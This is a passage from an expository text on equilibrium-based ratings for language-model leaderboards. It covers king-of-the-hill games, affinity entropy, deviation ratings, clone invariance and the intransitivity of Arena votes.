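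Liu and colleagues use the same reward in a game they call king-of-the-hill:

- The *king* picks a model and receives u, which runs from −1 to +1 in steps of one half and measures how much better the king's answer is than the rebel's.
- The *rebel* picks a model from the same list and receives −u, unless it has picked the king's model, in which case it receives −1.
- The *prompt player* picks a prompt and receives |u|, the size of the difference, whoever wins.

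Without the penalty for copying the king, both model players could settle on the same strong model. Every prompt would then produce a draw, and the prompt player would have no reason to prefer one over another. The penalty pushes the rebel to choose whichever other model does best against the king.

Each player has its own ratings, and Liu and colleagues use the king's as the ratings of the models. If x is an equilibrium, the rating of model a is

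rating(a) = u(a, x₋) − u(x)

where u(x) is the king's expected payoff at the equilibrium and u(a, x₋) is what the king would get by always playing a while the other two players kept to their strategies. This gain from switching to a is the model's regret with the sign reversed, so the best possible rating is zero.

### Two equilibria, two leaders

This game is not zero-sum, unlike the games behind Nash averaging. When the king wins by the full margin, the king and the prompt player each receive 1 and the rebel loses 1. The prompt player receives the same payoff as whichever model wins.

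To see the problem this causes, suppose there are three models, X, Y and Z, and two prompts. On the coding prompt, X beats both others by the full margin, and Y and Z draw. On the writing prompt, Y beats both others by the full margin, and X and Z draw.

One equilibrium is for the prompt player to pick coding, the king to pick X and the rebel to pick Y. The king and the prompt player already have the highest possible payoff, and the rebel gets −1 whatever it does, so no player gains by switching. By the same reasoning, another equilibrium is for the prompt player to pick writing, the king to pick Y and the rebel to pick X. X has a rating of 0 at the coding equilibrium and Y has a rating of 0 at the writing equilibrium, with the other two at −1 in each case. The same data can therefore put either X or Y at the top of the leaderboard, depending on which equilibrium is used.

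In a two-player zero-sum game, having several equilibria is mostly harmless. Each player can take its strategy from a different equilibrium, and the result is still an equilibrium with the same value. (The choice can still matter for other purposes. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026) shows that the equilibrium a solver returns in such games can depend systematically on the type of solver.) In the three-player game, strategies from different equilibria can't be safely combined. If the king and the rebel play X and Y, as in the coding equilibrium, but the prompt player chooses writing, the king loses by the full margin. Liu and colleagues compare this to driving on the left or on the right, where either convention works but mixing them is disastrous.

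The problem also occurs in measured data. The set of 17 language models and 500 prompts that Liu and colleagues studied has 80 equilibria in which no player randomises. There are 80 because, on each of five prompts, one model can be king against any of the 16 others. Gemini 1.5 Pro is king on two of these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two and Gemini 1.5 Flash on one. An analyst free to choose among the equilibria could rank any of these three models first.

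Marris and colleagues point out that even approximating an equilibrium to any desired accuracy is hard in general in games of this kind. An evaluation therefore needs a rule that picks one equilibrium, a practical way to compute it, and some assurance that adding copies doesn't change which equilibrium the rule picks.

### Why maximum entropy is no longer enough

Liu and colleagues use the game of chicken to show that copies can make Nash averaging's maximum-entropy rule fail outside zero-sum games. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets +1. If both go straight, they crash and both get −12.

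The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver goes straight with probability 1/12. If the other driver goes straight with probability q, the expected payoff is −q for swerving and (1 − q) − 12q for going straight. These are equal when q = 1/12.

If each driver's list of moves contains "straight" twice, the situation on the road stays the same but the entropies change. The table shows the sum of the entropies of the two drivers' strategies, with the probability of going straight split equally between the copies.

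| Equilibrium | One "straight" | Two copies of "straight" |
|---|---|---|
| Both drivers randomise | 0.574 | 0.689 |
| One swerves, the other goes straight | 0 | 0.693 |

In the original game, the rule picks the equilibrium in which both drivers randomise. Swerving and going straight do equally well there, so both have a rating of zero. With the copies, the equilibria in which only one driver swerves have slightly higher entropy, so the rule picks those instead. Going straight then has a rating of −11 for the driver who swerves, because it would cause a crash, and swerving has a rating of −1 for the driver who goes straight. Two such equilibria have the same entropy, so the rule no longer gives a single answer.

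Entropy counts each copy as a separate option, as it does with tied models in Nash averaging. Here, the copies add more entropy for a driver who always goes straight than for one who rarely does.

### Following a path to one equilibrium

Liu and colleagues replace the rule with a procedure that economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995. It starts from players who make mistakes. In a *logit equilibrium*, each player chooses move a with a probability proportional to

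e^(u(a)/τ)

where u(a) is the move's expected payoff against the other players' strategies. The temperature τ sets how careless the players are. At a very high temperature, payoffs hardly matter and every move is equally likely. As the temperature falls, the players choose better moves more and more reliably. The procedure starts with the single logit equilibrium at infinite temperature, lowers the temperature a little at a time, and follows the equilibrium as it shifts. The point it approaches as τ goes to zero is a Nash equilibrium, called the *limiting logit equilibrium*. Except in a negligible set of games, there is exactly one.

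In chicken, the path leads to the equilibrium in which both drivers randomise. But the path also starts from an even spread over the listed moves, so copies can send it elsewhere. The next table shows what happens if only the first driver's list contains "straight" twice. (If both lists do, the symmetry between the drivers happens to protect the result.)

| Temperature | Chance of going straight, no copies | First driver, with a copy | Second driver |
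|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 59% | 35% |
| 3 | 30% | 66% | 9% |
| 1 | 20% | 84% | under 0.1% |
| Limit of zero | 8.3% | 100% | 0% |

At the start, the first driver goes straight two thirds of the time only because two of the three entries are for going straight. The second driver responds by swerving more, which makes going straight safer for the first driver. The gap widens as the temperature falls, so the redundant entry moves the game to a different equilibrium.

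Liu and colleagues fix this by changing the starting point. They give each player a *target* distribution t and make the probability of move a proportional to t(a) e^(u(a)/τ). At infinite temperature the players now follow the target. If the target gives all copies of "straight" a combined probability of one half, however many there are, the path is the same as in the original game. Copies always have the same payoff, so at every temperature they together get the same probability as a single move with their combined target probability.

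### An entropy that counts copies once

The remaining task is to find such a target without marking the copies by hand. Liu and colleagues define *affinity entropy*, which accounts for how similar the moves are, and use the distribution that maximises it as the target.

Similarity comes from the payoffs. For two moves a and b of the same player, let D be the squared difference between their payoffs, averaged over every combination of choices by the other players. The similarity is then

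K(a, b) = e^(−D/(2σ)²)

This equals 1 when the two moves always have the same payoff and falls towards zero as they differ. The width σ decides how quickly it falls. Next, Liu and colleagues divide each column of the table K by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to get a table U. In the version that they used in their experiments, the affinity entropy of a mixture x is

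H(x) = 1 − Σᵢ (Σⱼ Uᵢⱼ xⱼ)²

The formula is simpler when every two moves are either exact copies or completely different. In a group of n copies with total probability m, each copy contributes m²/n to the sum, so the group contributes m². The entropy is therefore one minus the sum of the squared group totals, which is the chance that two independent draws from x come from different groups. It is highest when all groups have equal totals, however each group divides its total among its copies. In chicken with two copies of "straight", ordinary entropy is highest with one third on each move, while affinity entropy is highest with one half on swerving and one half on the two copies together.

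The other solution that Liu and colleagues tested is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which can be selected using the same target. It is a joint distribution over all the players' choices from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed choice. In chicken, a traffic light that lets each driver through half the time produces one. Both drivers average zero, while a driver who ignored the light would average −0.5 by always swerving and −5.5 by always going straight. Coarse correlated equilibria are easier to compute because their conditions are linear, and exactly one of them is closest to the target. Marris and colleagues' deviation ratings also use coarse correlated equilibria, but without having to select one.

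### A simulated race for first place

Liu and colleagues used a simulation with artificial models and prompts to test whether it matters which rating developers try to raise. Each model is a list of strengths in several separate skills, and each prompt is a list of weights on those skills that add up to one. When two models are compared on a prompt, the payoff is the difference between their strengths, weighted by the prompt.

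In each round, a developer makes random improvements to a model until it takes first place under the rating in use, and the new model joins the pool. The prompts stay fixed in one setting, while in the other each round also adds the best of 64 random prompts. Under Elo, the best prompt is the one with the largest average difference between pairs of models, a criterion similar to the one used to build the Arena-Hard benchmark. Under equilibrium ratings, it is the prompt with the highest rating.

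Liu and colleagues ran 32 trials and measured how evenly the models' strengths and the prompts' weights were spread over the skills. Evenness declined steadily under Elo, and declined further when new prompts were added, but it stayed steady under equilibrium ratings. In one trial they show in detail, the models that led under Elo improved almost entirely in one skill, while those that led under equilibrium ratings improved in one skill after another.

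Averaging causes the narrowing. If 40% of the prompts' weight is on the first of three skills and 30% is on each of the others, an extra point of strength in the first skill raises a model's average payoff by 0.4, compared with 0.3 for either of the others. Improving the first skill is therefore always the fastest way to the top. The models then differ most in that skill, so prompts that test it separate them best, and adding those prompts makes the skill even more valuable.

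At an equilibrium, the prompt player chooses prompts based only on differences between the models that the king and the rebel use. Once those models are about equally good at the first skill, prompts about it no longer separate them. The prompt player then switches to a skill in which they still differ, and the next model must be good at that skill to rank first.

This is a clear account of how a leaderboard could distort development, but much of it follows from the simulation's assumptions. The simulated developers care only about their rank, every skill is equally easy to improve, and progress in one skill never helps another. Real language models often improve at many skills together when they become larger or train on better data, which should weaken the effect. The simulation also treats breadth as the goal, but if 40% of users really do want the first skill, users would want developers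 to concentrate on it to some extent.

### Repeated prompts on Arena-Hard

For real models, Liu and colleagues used Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts from Arena chosen because they separate strong models. They needed a result for every pair of 17 language models on every prompt. Arena's votes don't provide this, because a visitor compares only two models on each prompt, so they used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to compare the answers. It judged each pair eight times on each prompt, four times in each order, to cancel out any preference for the answer shown first. With 136 pairs, that comes to 544,000 judgements.

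On the original prompts, the equilibrium rankings were close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving by a place or two. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first, though under the coarse correlated equilibrium it tied with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

Liu and colleagues then tried to lower Gemini 1.5 Pro's standing by adding copies of prompts on which it did badly. They drew the copies at random, with probability proportional to e^(−10ū), where ū was Gemini's average payoff on the prompt. A prompt was 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as another if Gemini's average payoff on it was 0.1 lower, and about 150 times as likely if it was 0.5 lower.

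With 250 copies in the set, Gemini 1.5 Pro had already fallen far down the Elo ranking, but it still ranked first under both equilibrium ratings with up to 500 copies. When Liu and colleagues used ordinary entropy instead of affinity entropy, the equilibrium rankings changed too, so a rule that picks a single equilibrium isn't enough.

Copied prompts keep their ratings but split the probability among themselves, as cloned models do in Nash averaging. Much of the probability goes to a few prompts on which the strongest models differ, and a prompt that only separates strong models from weak ones has little influence.

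Exact copies are mathematically guaranteed not to change the ranking, so this result mainly checks that the solver works. The attack was also far larger than ordinary repetition. With 250 copies, a third of all prompts were there to hurt one model. By comparison, the strawberry question made up 0.15% of the votes that Jung and colleagues studied, and greetings made up about 2% of Arena's own count. A determined manipulator might do more, but accidental repetition on this scale can't move an average very far.

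The original equilibrium ranking looked sensible, which is more informative because so many other equilibria were available. Liu and colleagues searched for others whose ratings were as different as possible, and found 127 in which no player could gain more than 0.01 by changing strategy. They then asked how well each player would do by following one of the 128 equilibria while the other players followed different ones. The equilibrium that their procedure had selected had the highest total payoff across the three players, and game theorists would call it the least risky. That is reassuring about the procedure, but it is a strange reason to prefer one leaderboard to another, because no one involved in a leaderboard has to guess what others will do, as drivers do when choosing a side of the road.

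Small rating differences between the top models, and therefore their order, may also come from where the solver stopped. In an exact equilibrium, every model played with positive probability has a rating of zero, as in Nash averaging. Liu and colleagues' solver stops once no player can gain more than 0.001, or at a temperature of 0.01, but they count two models as tied only if their ratings are within 0.0001.

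### When the copies are not exact

People rarely send exact copies of a prompt, and even when they do, the models' answers vary. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with near-copies, adding a random amount between −0.01 and 0.01 to each payoff. The guarantee no longer applies in this case. They report that the equilibrium rankings still got worse only gradually, even with 1,000 added prompts, while the Elo ranking became steadily more distorted.

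It isn't clear that affinity entropy is what kept the rankings fairly steady. Liu and colleagues set the variance of the similarity formula, σ², to 0.000001. The noise added to a near-copy gives it an average squared difference of about 0.000033 from its original, which the formula converts to a similarity of about 0.0002, where 1 means identical. Two different near-copies of the same prompt are even less similar. The method would therefore treat all of them as separate prompts, much as ordinary entropy does, yet ordinary entropy failed with exact copies. Either the similarity measure was wider in practice than the reported variance would make it, or something else about the game kept the rankings fairly steady.

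The same setting would miss most real duplicates. Suppose two people send the same prompt and the judge gives the same verdicts both times, except that one of the eight judgements for one of the 136 pairs moves by half a point. The average squared difference is about 0.000027, and the similarity is about 0.001. The method would therefore count the prompt twice because of one changed verdict out of 1,088.

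A larger σ would group near-copies together, but the method could then lose its exact invariance to copied prompts. The difference between two models is an average over all the prompts in the set, including the copies. When σ is large enough for models to count as partly similar, adding copies of a prompt changes how similar they appear, which changes the target and possibly the equilibrium. A tiny σ avoids this because any two distinct models count as completely different.

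This tension also arises outside affinity entropy. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) call guarantees for exact copies "very brittle" because they stop applying once a copy differs even slightly. The paper looks for weights that change smoothly with the distance between tasks, and finds that some natural requirements conflict. If a method treats symmetric tasks alike and keeps a cluster's total weight nearly constant as near-copies join it, it must sometimes give very different weights to two tasks that are almost the same. The paper settles for a weaker rule, under which adding a near-copy affects only the weights of tasks close to it.

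Their method also needs someone to decide how to measure the distance between tasks. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) deals with a similar problem in learning from human preferences, where the near-copies are alternative answers. Its estimates stay robust when near-copies are added to the data, but its weights depend on a chosen space of possible answers. An analyst could compare prompts by wording, topic or the models' results, and each choice would group the prompts differently. If two prompts have nothing in common except that the same models do well on both, affinity entropy would treat them as copies, but someone deciding what a benchmark should cover might want to treat them as distinct.

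### The judge and the prompt player's reward

Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the judge and the top-ranked model. Language models tend to favour their own answers, so Gemini's first place is poor evidence that it was the best of the 17 models. Liu and colleagues warn against treating their ranking as an objective assessment. This possible bias doesn't undermine the comparison between Elo and equilibrium ratings under attack, because both used the same judgements.

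The prompt player could even make a biased judge more influential. Suppose a judge is fair on most prompts but strongly prefers its own style on a few. Those few have little effect on an average over 500 prompts, but they show large differences between the leading models, and the prompt player gives more weight to such prompts. In three of the five prompts behind the 80 equilibria, the king was a Gemini model, and in one of those it was Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller and cheaper of the two. That fits with a judge that favours its own family, although the Gemini answers may simply have been better.

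Random variation can have a similar effect. If two models are equally good on a prompt and the judge declares a clear winner at random each time, the mean of eight verdicts will still differ from zero by about 0.27 on average. The prompt player receives the size of the difference regardless of its direction, so chance differences count as separation. With 500 prompts to choose from, the player will find some on which chance produced an unusually large difference.

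The designers chose this reward to compare models where they differ. That is a reasonable aim, but someone who wanted to know which model fails least often would choose a different reward. Such choices can change the results. When Marris and colleagues rated a set of Atari-playing programs, four tied for first place with a task player rewarded for low scores, and three tied with one rewarded for large differences. The extra penalty for a rebel who copies the king is also a design choice, and it partly explains why a single lopsided prompt can produce 16 equilibria.

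Liu and colleagues split each model's rating under the coarse correlated equilibrium into contributions from the rebel's choices, which at least lets a reader see where the rating comes from. The three leading models each gained most from contests with other models of their own family. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may release a model partly because it compares well with their own earlier or smaller ones. Contests with the openly available Mistral and Llama models lowered all three ratings. The judge's preferences also affect these findings.

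Repeating the study with several independent judges and current models would answer some of these doubts, but no such replication seems to have appeared by December 2026. One obstacle is the cost of collecting judgements. Liu and colleagues say that their method can handle tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models on ordinary hardware, but the models' responses to each prompt must first be compared. With 40 models and 10,000 prompts, eight judgements per pair of models on each prompt would come to more than 62 million.

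Recent evaluations of new models have mostly avoided weighting tasks by reporting results for each task separately. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), for example, covers models as recent as Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on ten games, and fits a separate set of Bradley-Terry ratings for each game. In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon leads the 39 models by 188 points. Readers must then decide how much chess should count relative to checkers, which is manageable with ten games but not with 500 prompts.

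## Deviation ratings

Liu and colleagues got a unique rating by following a path to one equilibrium. *Deviation ratings*, which Marris and colleagues introduced in 2025, allow several equilibria to remain, as long as each model's rating is the same under all of them.

### What a player loses by committing to one choice

The method uses coarse correlated equilibria, such as the traffic light in the game of chicken. Let σ be a joint distribution over all the players' choices, and let G_p be the payoff of player p. The *deviation gain* of a choice a′ is

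δ_p(a′) = Σₐ σ(a) [G_p(a′, a₋ₚ) − G_p(a)]

Here a is a profile with one choice for each player, and a₋ₚ is the other players' choices in it. The formula compares always choosing a′ with following the joint distribution σ. If no deviation gain is positive, σ is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Under the traffic light, the deviation gains are −0.5 for always swerving and −5.5 for always going straight.

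A deviation rating is the deviation gain under the *strictest* equilibrium, the one in which a player loses the most by deviating. In chicken, the strictest equilibrium is the traffic light, so the ratings are −0.5 and −5.5. Listing "straight" twice changes neither rating, although it changed which equilibrium the maximum-entropy rule selected.

### Minimise, freeze, repeat

The algorithm has three steps:

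1. Find a joint distribution that makes the largest deviation gain, over all players and choices, as small as possible.
2. Some gains equal this ceiling in every distribution that achieves it. Record them as ratings and freeze them.
3. Keep the frozen gains fixed, minimise the largest of the others, and continue until every choice has a rating.

Deviation gains are linear in σ, so each round is a linear program. The solver also returns a dual variable for each gain, and any gain whose dual variable is nonzero has to be frozen. Every round freezes at least one gain, so there are never more rounds than choices.

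The tied-models example from the discussion of Nash averaging illustrates two rounds. X and Y draw, X beats Z 90% of the time, and Y beats Z 60% of the time. Payoffs are win rates minus one half.

The lowest possible ceiling in the first round is zero, because the two players' largest gains can't both be negative. Each player has some fixed choice that at least breaks even against any mixture, and the players' current payoffs add up to zero. Keeping the ceiling at zero also rules out Z, because a player could profit by choosing X against an opponent who sometimes chose Z. The opponent therefore mixes only X and Y. Both choices break even against that mixture, so their ratings freeze at 0.

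The first round doesn't settle how the opponent divides its choices between X and Y. Z's gain is −0.4 if the opponent always picks X and −0.1 if it always picks Y. The second round minimizes this gain, so Z's rating is −0.4.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0 | 0 | open |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Nash average | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Nash average with a second copy of Y | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |

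With a second copy of Y, the deviation ratings stay at 0, 0 and −0.40.

### The coding and writing prompts again

The method is meant for games with more than two players. In the earlier three-player example, X beats both other models on the coding prompt, Y beats both on the writing prompt, and all other contests are draws. One Nash equilibrium put X first and another put Y first. Suppose now that a model scores 1 on the prompt it wins and 0 otherwise, that each model player receives the difference between the two scores, and that the prompt player receives the size of that difference. (Marris and colleagues have no extra penalty for picking the same model as the opponent.)

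If both model players always used the best model for the prompt, each would lose ½ by committing to X or to Y. But every contest would be a draw, so the prompt player would lose nothing by committing to one prompt. The strictest equilibrium is a compromise, with a probability of one quarter for each of these cases:

- The prompt is coding and both players use X.
- The prompt is coding, one player uses X and the other uses Z.
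- The prompt is writing and both players use Y.
- The prompt is writing, one player uses Y and the other uses Z.

Committing to X, Y, coding or writing now lowers a player's expected payoff by ¼, and no joint distribution makes all four losses larger. The first round therefore fixes all four ratings at −0.25. The second round sets Z's rating at −0.75. X and Y tie for first place, and the analyst can't favour either one through the choice of equilibrium.

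### Why copies change nothing

Entering a model twice adds one deviation gain to the linear programs, along with the profiles in which a player uses the copy. The copy's gain equals the original's under every joint distribution, so any upper bound on the original's gain already applies to the copy's, and the new constraint is redundant. Each new profile has the same payoffs as the profile with the original model in its place, so moving probability from one to the other changes no gain. The possible combinations of gains are therefore the same as before, and so is the result of every round.

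The algorithm minimises a maximum to make the ratings clone-invariant. The largest number in a list stays the same when an entry appears twice, but a sum or an entropy can change. Marris and colleagues know of no useful selection rule with this property apart from ones based on the maximum or minimum. They add that a strict equilibrium is more stable and tends to have higher payoffs, but this is a weaker reason for the choice because no one on a leaderboard is deciding whether to leave an equilibrium.

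Like the other guarantees for copies, this one covers only exact copies. In *Spectral Ratings*, Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on deviation ratings, point out that methods based on payoffs may treat noisy versions of one prompt as different strategies. Their method compares the meanings of prompts, using a language model's numerical representation of the text, and gives less weight to prompts that resemble many others. They tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions in their data, and found that 740 questions had an exact or near copy. Correcting for this reversed the order of only 21 of the 2,850 pairs of models in a ranking of 76. Redundancy may matter more in uncurated prompts.

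### How it relates to Nash averaging

In a coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, each player's choices, taken alone, follow a Nash equilibrium strategy, and each player's expected payoff is the value of the game. A model's deviation gain is therefore its expected payoff against the opponent's equilibrium mixture minus that value, which is its Nash average shifted by a constant.

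When models play each other, the value of the game is zero, so a model's deviation rating equals its Nash average. In Balduzzi and colleagues' example with agents and tasks, the value is 85.06, so the agents' Nash averages of 85.06, 85.00 and 85.06 become deviation ratings of 0, −0.06 and 0.

The exception is a game with several equilibria, such as the one with X, Y and Z, where Z's rating is −0.40 by one method and −0.25 by the other. According to the published proof, the choice between equilibria doesn't matter because they all have the same value. The players' payoffs are the same in every equilibrium, but the ratings of models outside the support can differ.

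Like Nash averages, deviation ratings can change sharply after a small change in the results. If Y beat X in 50.1% of their games, the equilibrium would put all its weight on Y, and Z's rating would rise from −0.40 to −0.10.

### The other guarantees

Marris and colleagues also prove that deviation ratings always exist, are unique and are never positive. They exist because every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. In games that aren't zero-sum, even the best rating can be below zero, as in the coding and writing example.

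The ratings *preserve dominance*. A new version that does at least as well as the old one against every opponent on every prompt can't get a lower rating. It can get the same rating, though, even if it is better.

*Mixture invariance* extends clone invariance to mixtures of models. Suppose a company enters a service that randomly sends 60% of prompts to model A and 40% to model B. If every player's payoffs against the service are the same weighted average of the payoffs against A and B, the service's rating is 0.6 times A's plus 0.4 times B's, and no other rating changes. The property doesn't cover a service that chooses the better model for each prompt, which could deserve a higher rating than either model.

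Marris and colleagues illustrate this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players receive a large penalty for matching moves and some wins are worth more than others. They add a fourth strategy that plays the game's Nash equilibrium. A plain average ranks rock first, then paper, then the equilibrium strategy, then scissors. When they fill the pool with random mixtures that mostly play paper, the plain average ranks scissors first. The deviation ratings give every strategy the same score in both pools.

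*Offset invariance* means the ratings don't change if a player receives a bonus or penalty that depends only on the other players' choices. This property makes the method's main test on language models much easier to interpret.

### LiveBench

LiveBench is a benchmark that scored language models on 18 tasks in the version Marris and colleagues used, which dates from August 2024. They chose it over Arena because it has a score for every model on every task. If T(m, t) is the score of model m on task t, the payoffs are

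- T(m_A, t) − T(m_B, t) for the player who picks model m_A,
- the negative of this for the player who picks m_B,
- the absolute value of the difference for the player who picks the task.

The two-player version of Nash averaging instead rewards choosing tasks on which agents score low, which can distort the ranking. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested how well ranking methods recover a known order from noisy scores. In a simulation with eight agents and 50 tasks, the average error of the two-player version was about 14 times that of Elo. They attribute this to the adversarial choice of tasks. They didn't test deviation ratings, and a test with one true order suits Elo.

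In the LiveBench game, the opponent's score is an offset and cancels out of the deviation gain. If w(t) is the probability of task t at the equilibrium, the rating of model m is

rating(m) = Σₜ w(t) T(m, t) − c

where c is the same for every model. The rating is therefore a weighted average of the 18 task scores, shifted by a constant. All the game theory goes into choosing the weights.

A plain average and Elo gave nearly identical ratings. The deviation ratings put four models in joint first place, and Marris and colleagues split each rating by task to show where it came from:

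| Model | Where it was strong |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Writing code to solve programming problems |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Summarising |
| GPT-4o | "Connections", a puzzle about grouping words |
| Llama 3.1 405B | "Other", apparently the remaining tasks combined |

All four models are long out of date, but the mechanism still applies. The weights settle where the leading models' advantages on different tasks cancel out, so a task on which they all do equally well gets little weight, however useful it is.

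### Using the ratings to improve a population

Ratings also influence which models developers keep working on. Marris and colleagues simulated this with small games that a computer can analyse completely. They started with eight random policies for each player, rated them, replaced the bottom quarter with new random policies, and repeated the process.

After each round, they computed a coarse correlated equilibrium of the current pool and measured how much each player could gain by deviating to any policy in the full game. The sum of these gains is zero if the pool's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game.

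In a three-player version of Kuhn poker, a very simple zero-sum card game, selecting policies by either deviation rating or average payoff shrank the gap. In Sheriff, a non-zero-sum negotiation game about smuggling and bribes, only selecting by deviation rating shrank the gap.

This result supports the method where its designers expected an advantage, but one game of each kind is a small sample. The measure also favours the ratings because it uses the same kind of equilibrium. Average payoffs changed in about the same way under both methods, so the population selected with deviation ratings was closer to equilibrium but didn't earn higher payoffs. The simulation also replaced weak policies with random ones instead of training any, whereas a developer usually improves on the best model available.

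### Filling the table

The linear programs need a variable for every profile. With 40 models and 18 tasks there are 40 × 40 × 18 = 28,800 profiles, which an ordinary computer can handle. With 10,000 prompts instead of the 18 tasks there are 16 million, and the algorithm might need about 10,000 rounds. The two model players are interchangeable, which removes nearly half the variables, and profiles with identical payoffs can share a variable. The running time is polynomial in the size of the payoff table, but each extra player multiplies that size, so adding a player who chooses among 20 groups of users would make the table 20 times larger.

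Collecting the results can take more work than solving the game. If each answer gets its own score, 40 models and 10,000 prompts require 400,000 scores, from which all the pairwise payoffs can be calculated by subtraction. This isn't possible for open-ended chat when a judge has to compare the answers in pairs.

On Kaggle's Game Arena, the platform described in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, 39 models played 147,015 matches at a cost of $1.44 million. A full table, with every scheduled pair playing its full quota, would have cost $3.81 million. The platform saved the difference by playing fewer matches between two models once a Bradley-Terry fit showed with confidence which was stronger. Pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5% of their quota. This is efficient if strength falls on a single scale, but it leaves little data on any pair whose results depart from that scale.

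Three of the researchers behind deviation ratings helped write the Kaggle paper, yet its overall leaderboard uses Bradley-Terry with equal weight for each game. The paper's stated limitations include assuming a single transitive strength and weighting redundant games equally. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports a contest in which language-model agents had reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Deviation ratings were designed for this kind of game, but the organisers relied mainly on Elo because it is simple and widely used, and added three voting rules as a check. No public leaderboard seems to have adopted deviation ratings by December 2026.

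*Nash without Numbers* (Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium without numerical payoffs, for players who can only rank their options given what the others do. A voting rule replaces the expected payoff. This would suit judges who can say which answer is better but not by how much. However, even two-player adversarial games can then lose the zero-sum structure that makes equilibria easy to compute.

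### What a tie tells the reader

Marris and colleagues defend the four-way tie on LiveBench by arguing that if each of several models is best at something, ranking one above another requires further assumptions about which tasks matter. Using a plain average implicitly involves such an assumption, because it gives more weight to the kinds of task that the benchmark includes more of.

But the tie also depends on the assumption that prompts with identical results can be counted as copies of one prompt. Suppose that nine prompts on nine different subjects replace the coding prompt in the earlier example, and that X beats the other models on all of them by the same full margin. Y still wins only the writing prompt. X's average score is now 0.9 and Y's is 0.1, yet both keep a deviation rating of −0.25, even if the nine subjects are useful in different ways. The equal ratings don't show that X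 is better at nine things out of ten, which most users would want to know.

The Atari results suggest that this concern also arises in practice. Marris and colleagues trace the three-way tie in their three-player version to one or two games per program: *Solaris* for one program, *Pitfall* for another, and *Asteroids* and *Beam Rider* for the third. The human player rose from 18th of 20 on the plain average to 7th.

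A tie is therefore useful as a shortlist, particularly if the leaderboard also publishes each model's results by task, but users need more information to choose from it. On LiveBench, a user who knows that 70% of their work is coding can give coding that weight in the average, which will usually rank the models without ties.

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) finds a separate set of winners for each prompt, task or group of users. Each of these contexts has its own two-player game, and the winners are the models in the support of its equilibrium. The method also addresses the missing comparisons that kept Marris and colleagues from using Arena. It uses a statistical model to predict the missing results from similar contexts, and a correction to reduce the effect of the model's errors on the equilibrium.

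To make each equilibrium unique and stable, Ma and colleagues add a penalty to the game, typically one that discourages putting too much probability on one model. Small errors in the payoffs then cause only small changes in the equilibrium, which deviation ratings can't guarantee. But as with other smoothed equilibria, clone invariance is lost, because two copies of a model incur a smaller penalty than one and so together get a larger share.

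## How intransitive language-model populations are

Nash averaging adds nothing to Bradley-Terry when one score per model explains every result. Equilibrium ratings differ most from ordinary scores when the results contain cycles, so their usefulness depends on how common cycles are among language models.

A table of results can contain a cycle for several reasons:

- Each model may have strengths that beat one rival but not another, even when the results are averaged over all prompts. The equilibrium methods were designed for this case.
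- Different users, languages or tasks may each have a consistent order, and a cycle may appear only when their votes go into one table.
- The judge may be inconsistent, preferring answer A to B, B to C and C to A.
- There may be so few votes that a close match points the wrong way by chance.

### Measuring intransitivity

The simplest measure is the number of circular triples, meaning sets of three models that form a cycle. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula that needs only the number of opponents that each model beats. If there are n models, every pair has a winner, and model i beats sᵢ opponents, then

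circular triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σᵢ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

The first term counts all the triples. The second counts the triples that aren't circular, in which one model beats both of the others. With eight models there are 56 triples, of which at most 20 can be circular. If coin tosses decided every match-up, 14 would be circular on average.

A count like this gives a 51% win rate the same weight as a 99% one. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, note that the count need not rise steadily as results move further from a consistent order. They also set out three standard grades of transitivity, which apply when A wins at least half its contests with B, and B wins at least half its contests with C.

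- Under *weak* transitivity, A wins at least half its contests with C.
- Under *moderate* transitivity, A's win rate against C is at least the smaller of the other two win rates.
- Under *strong* transitivity, it is at least the larger of them.

The Bradley-Terry model implies strong stochastic transitivity, while a cycle violates even weak stochastic transitivity. The largest study of Arena's votes found a kind of departure from Bradley-Terry that violates the strong form but not the weak one.

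### Votes between relatives

Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They started from an old idea in the theory of choice. When two options are nearly identical, people compare them on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more reliably than its overall appeal would suggest. To test this, they added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

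log-odds that i beats j = kᵢⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The multiplier is 1 for models from different labs and is estimated from the data for each kind of related model. The table shows the results for pairs with enough votes. The main estimates exclude ties.

| Relation | Pairs | Multiplier | 95% interval | With ties as half wins | In 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 | 1.24 |
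| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Same lab, different generation | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.17 |

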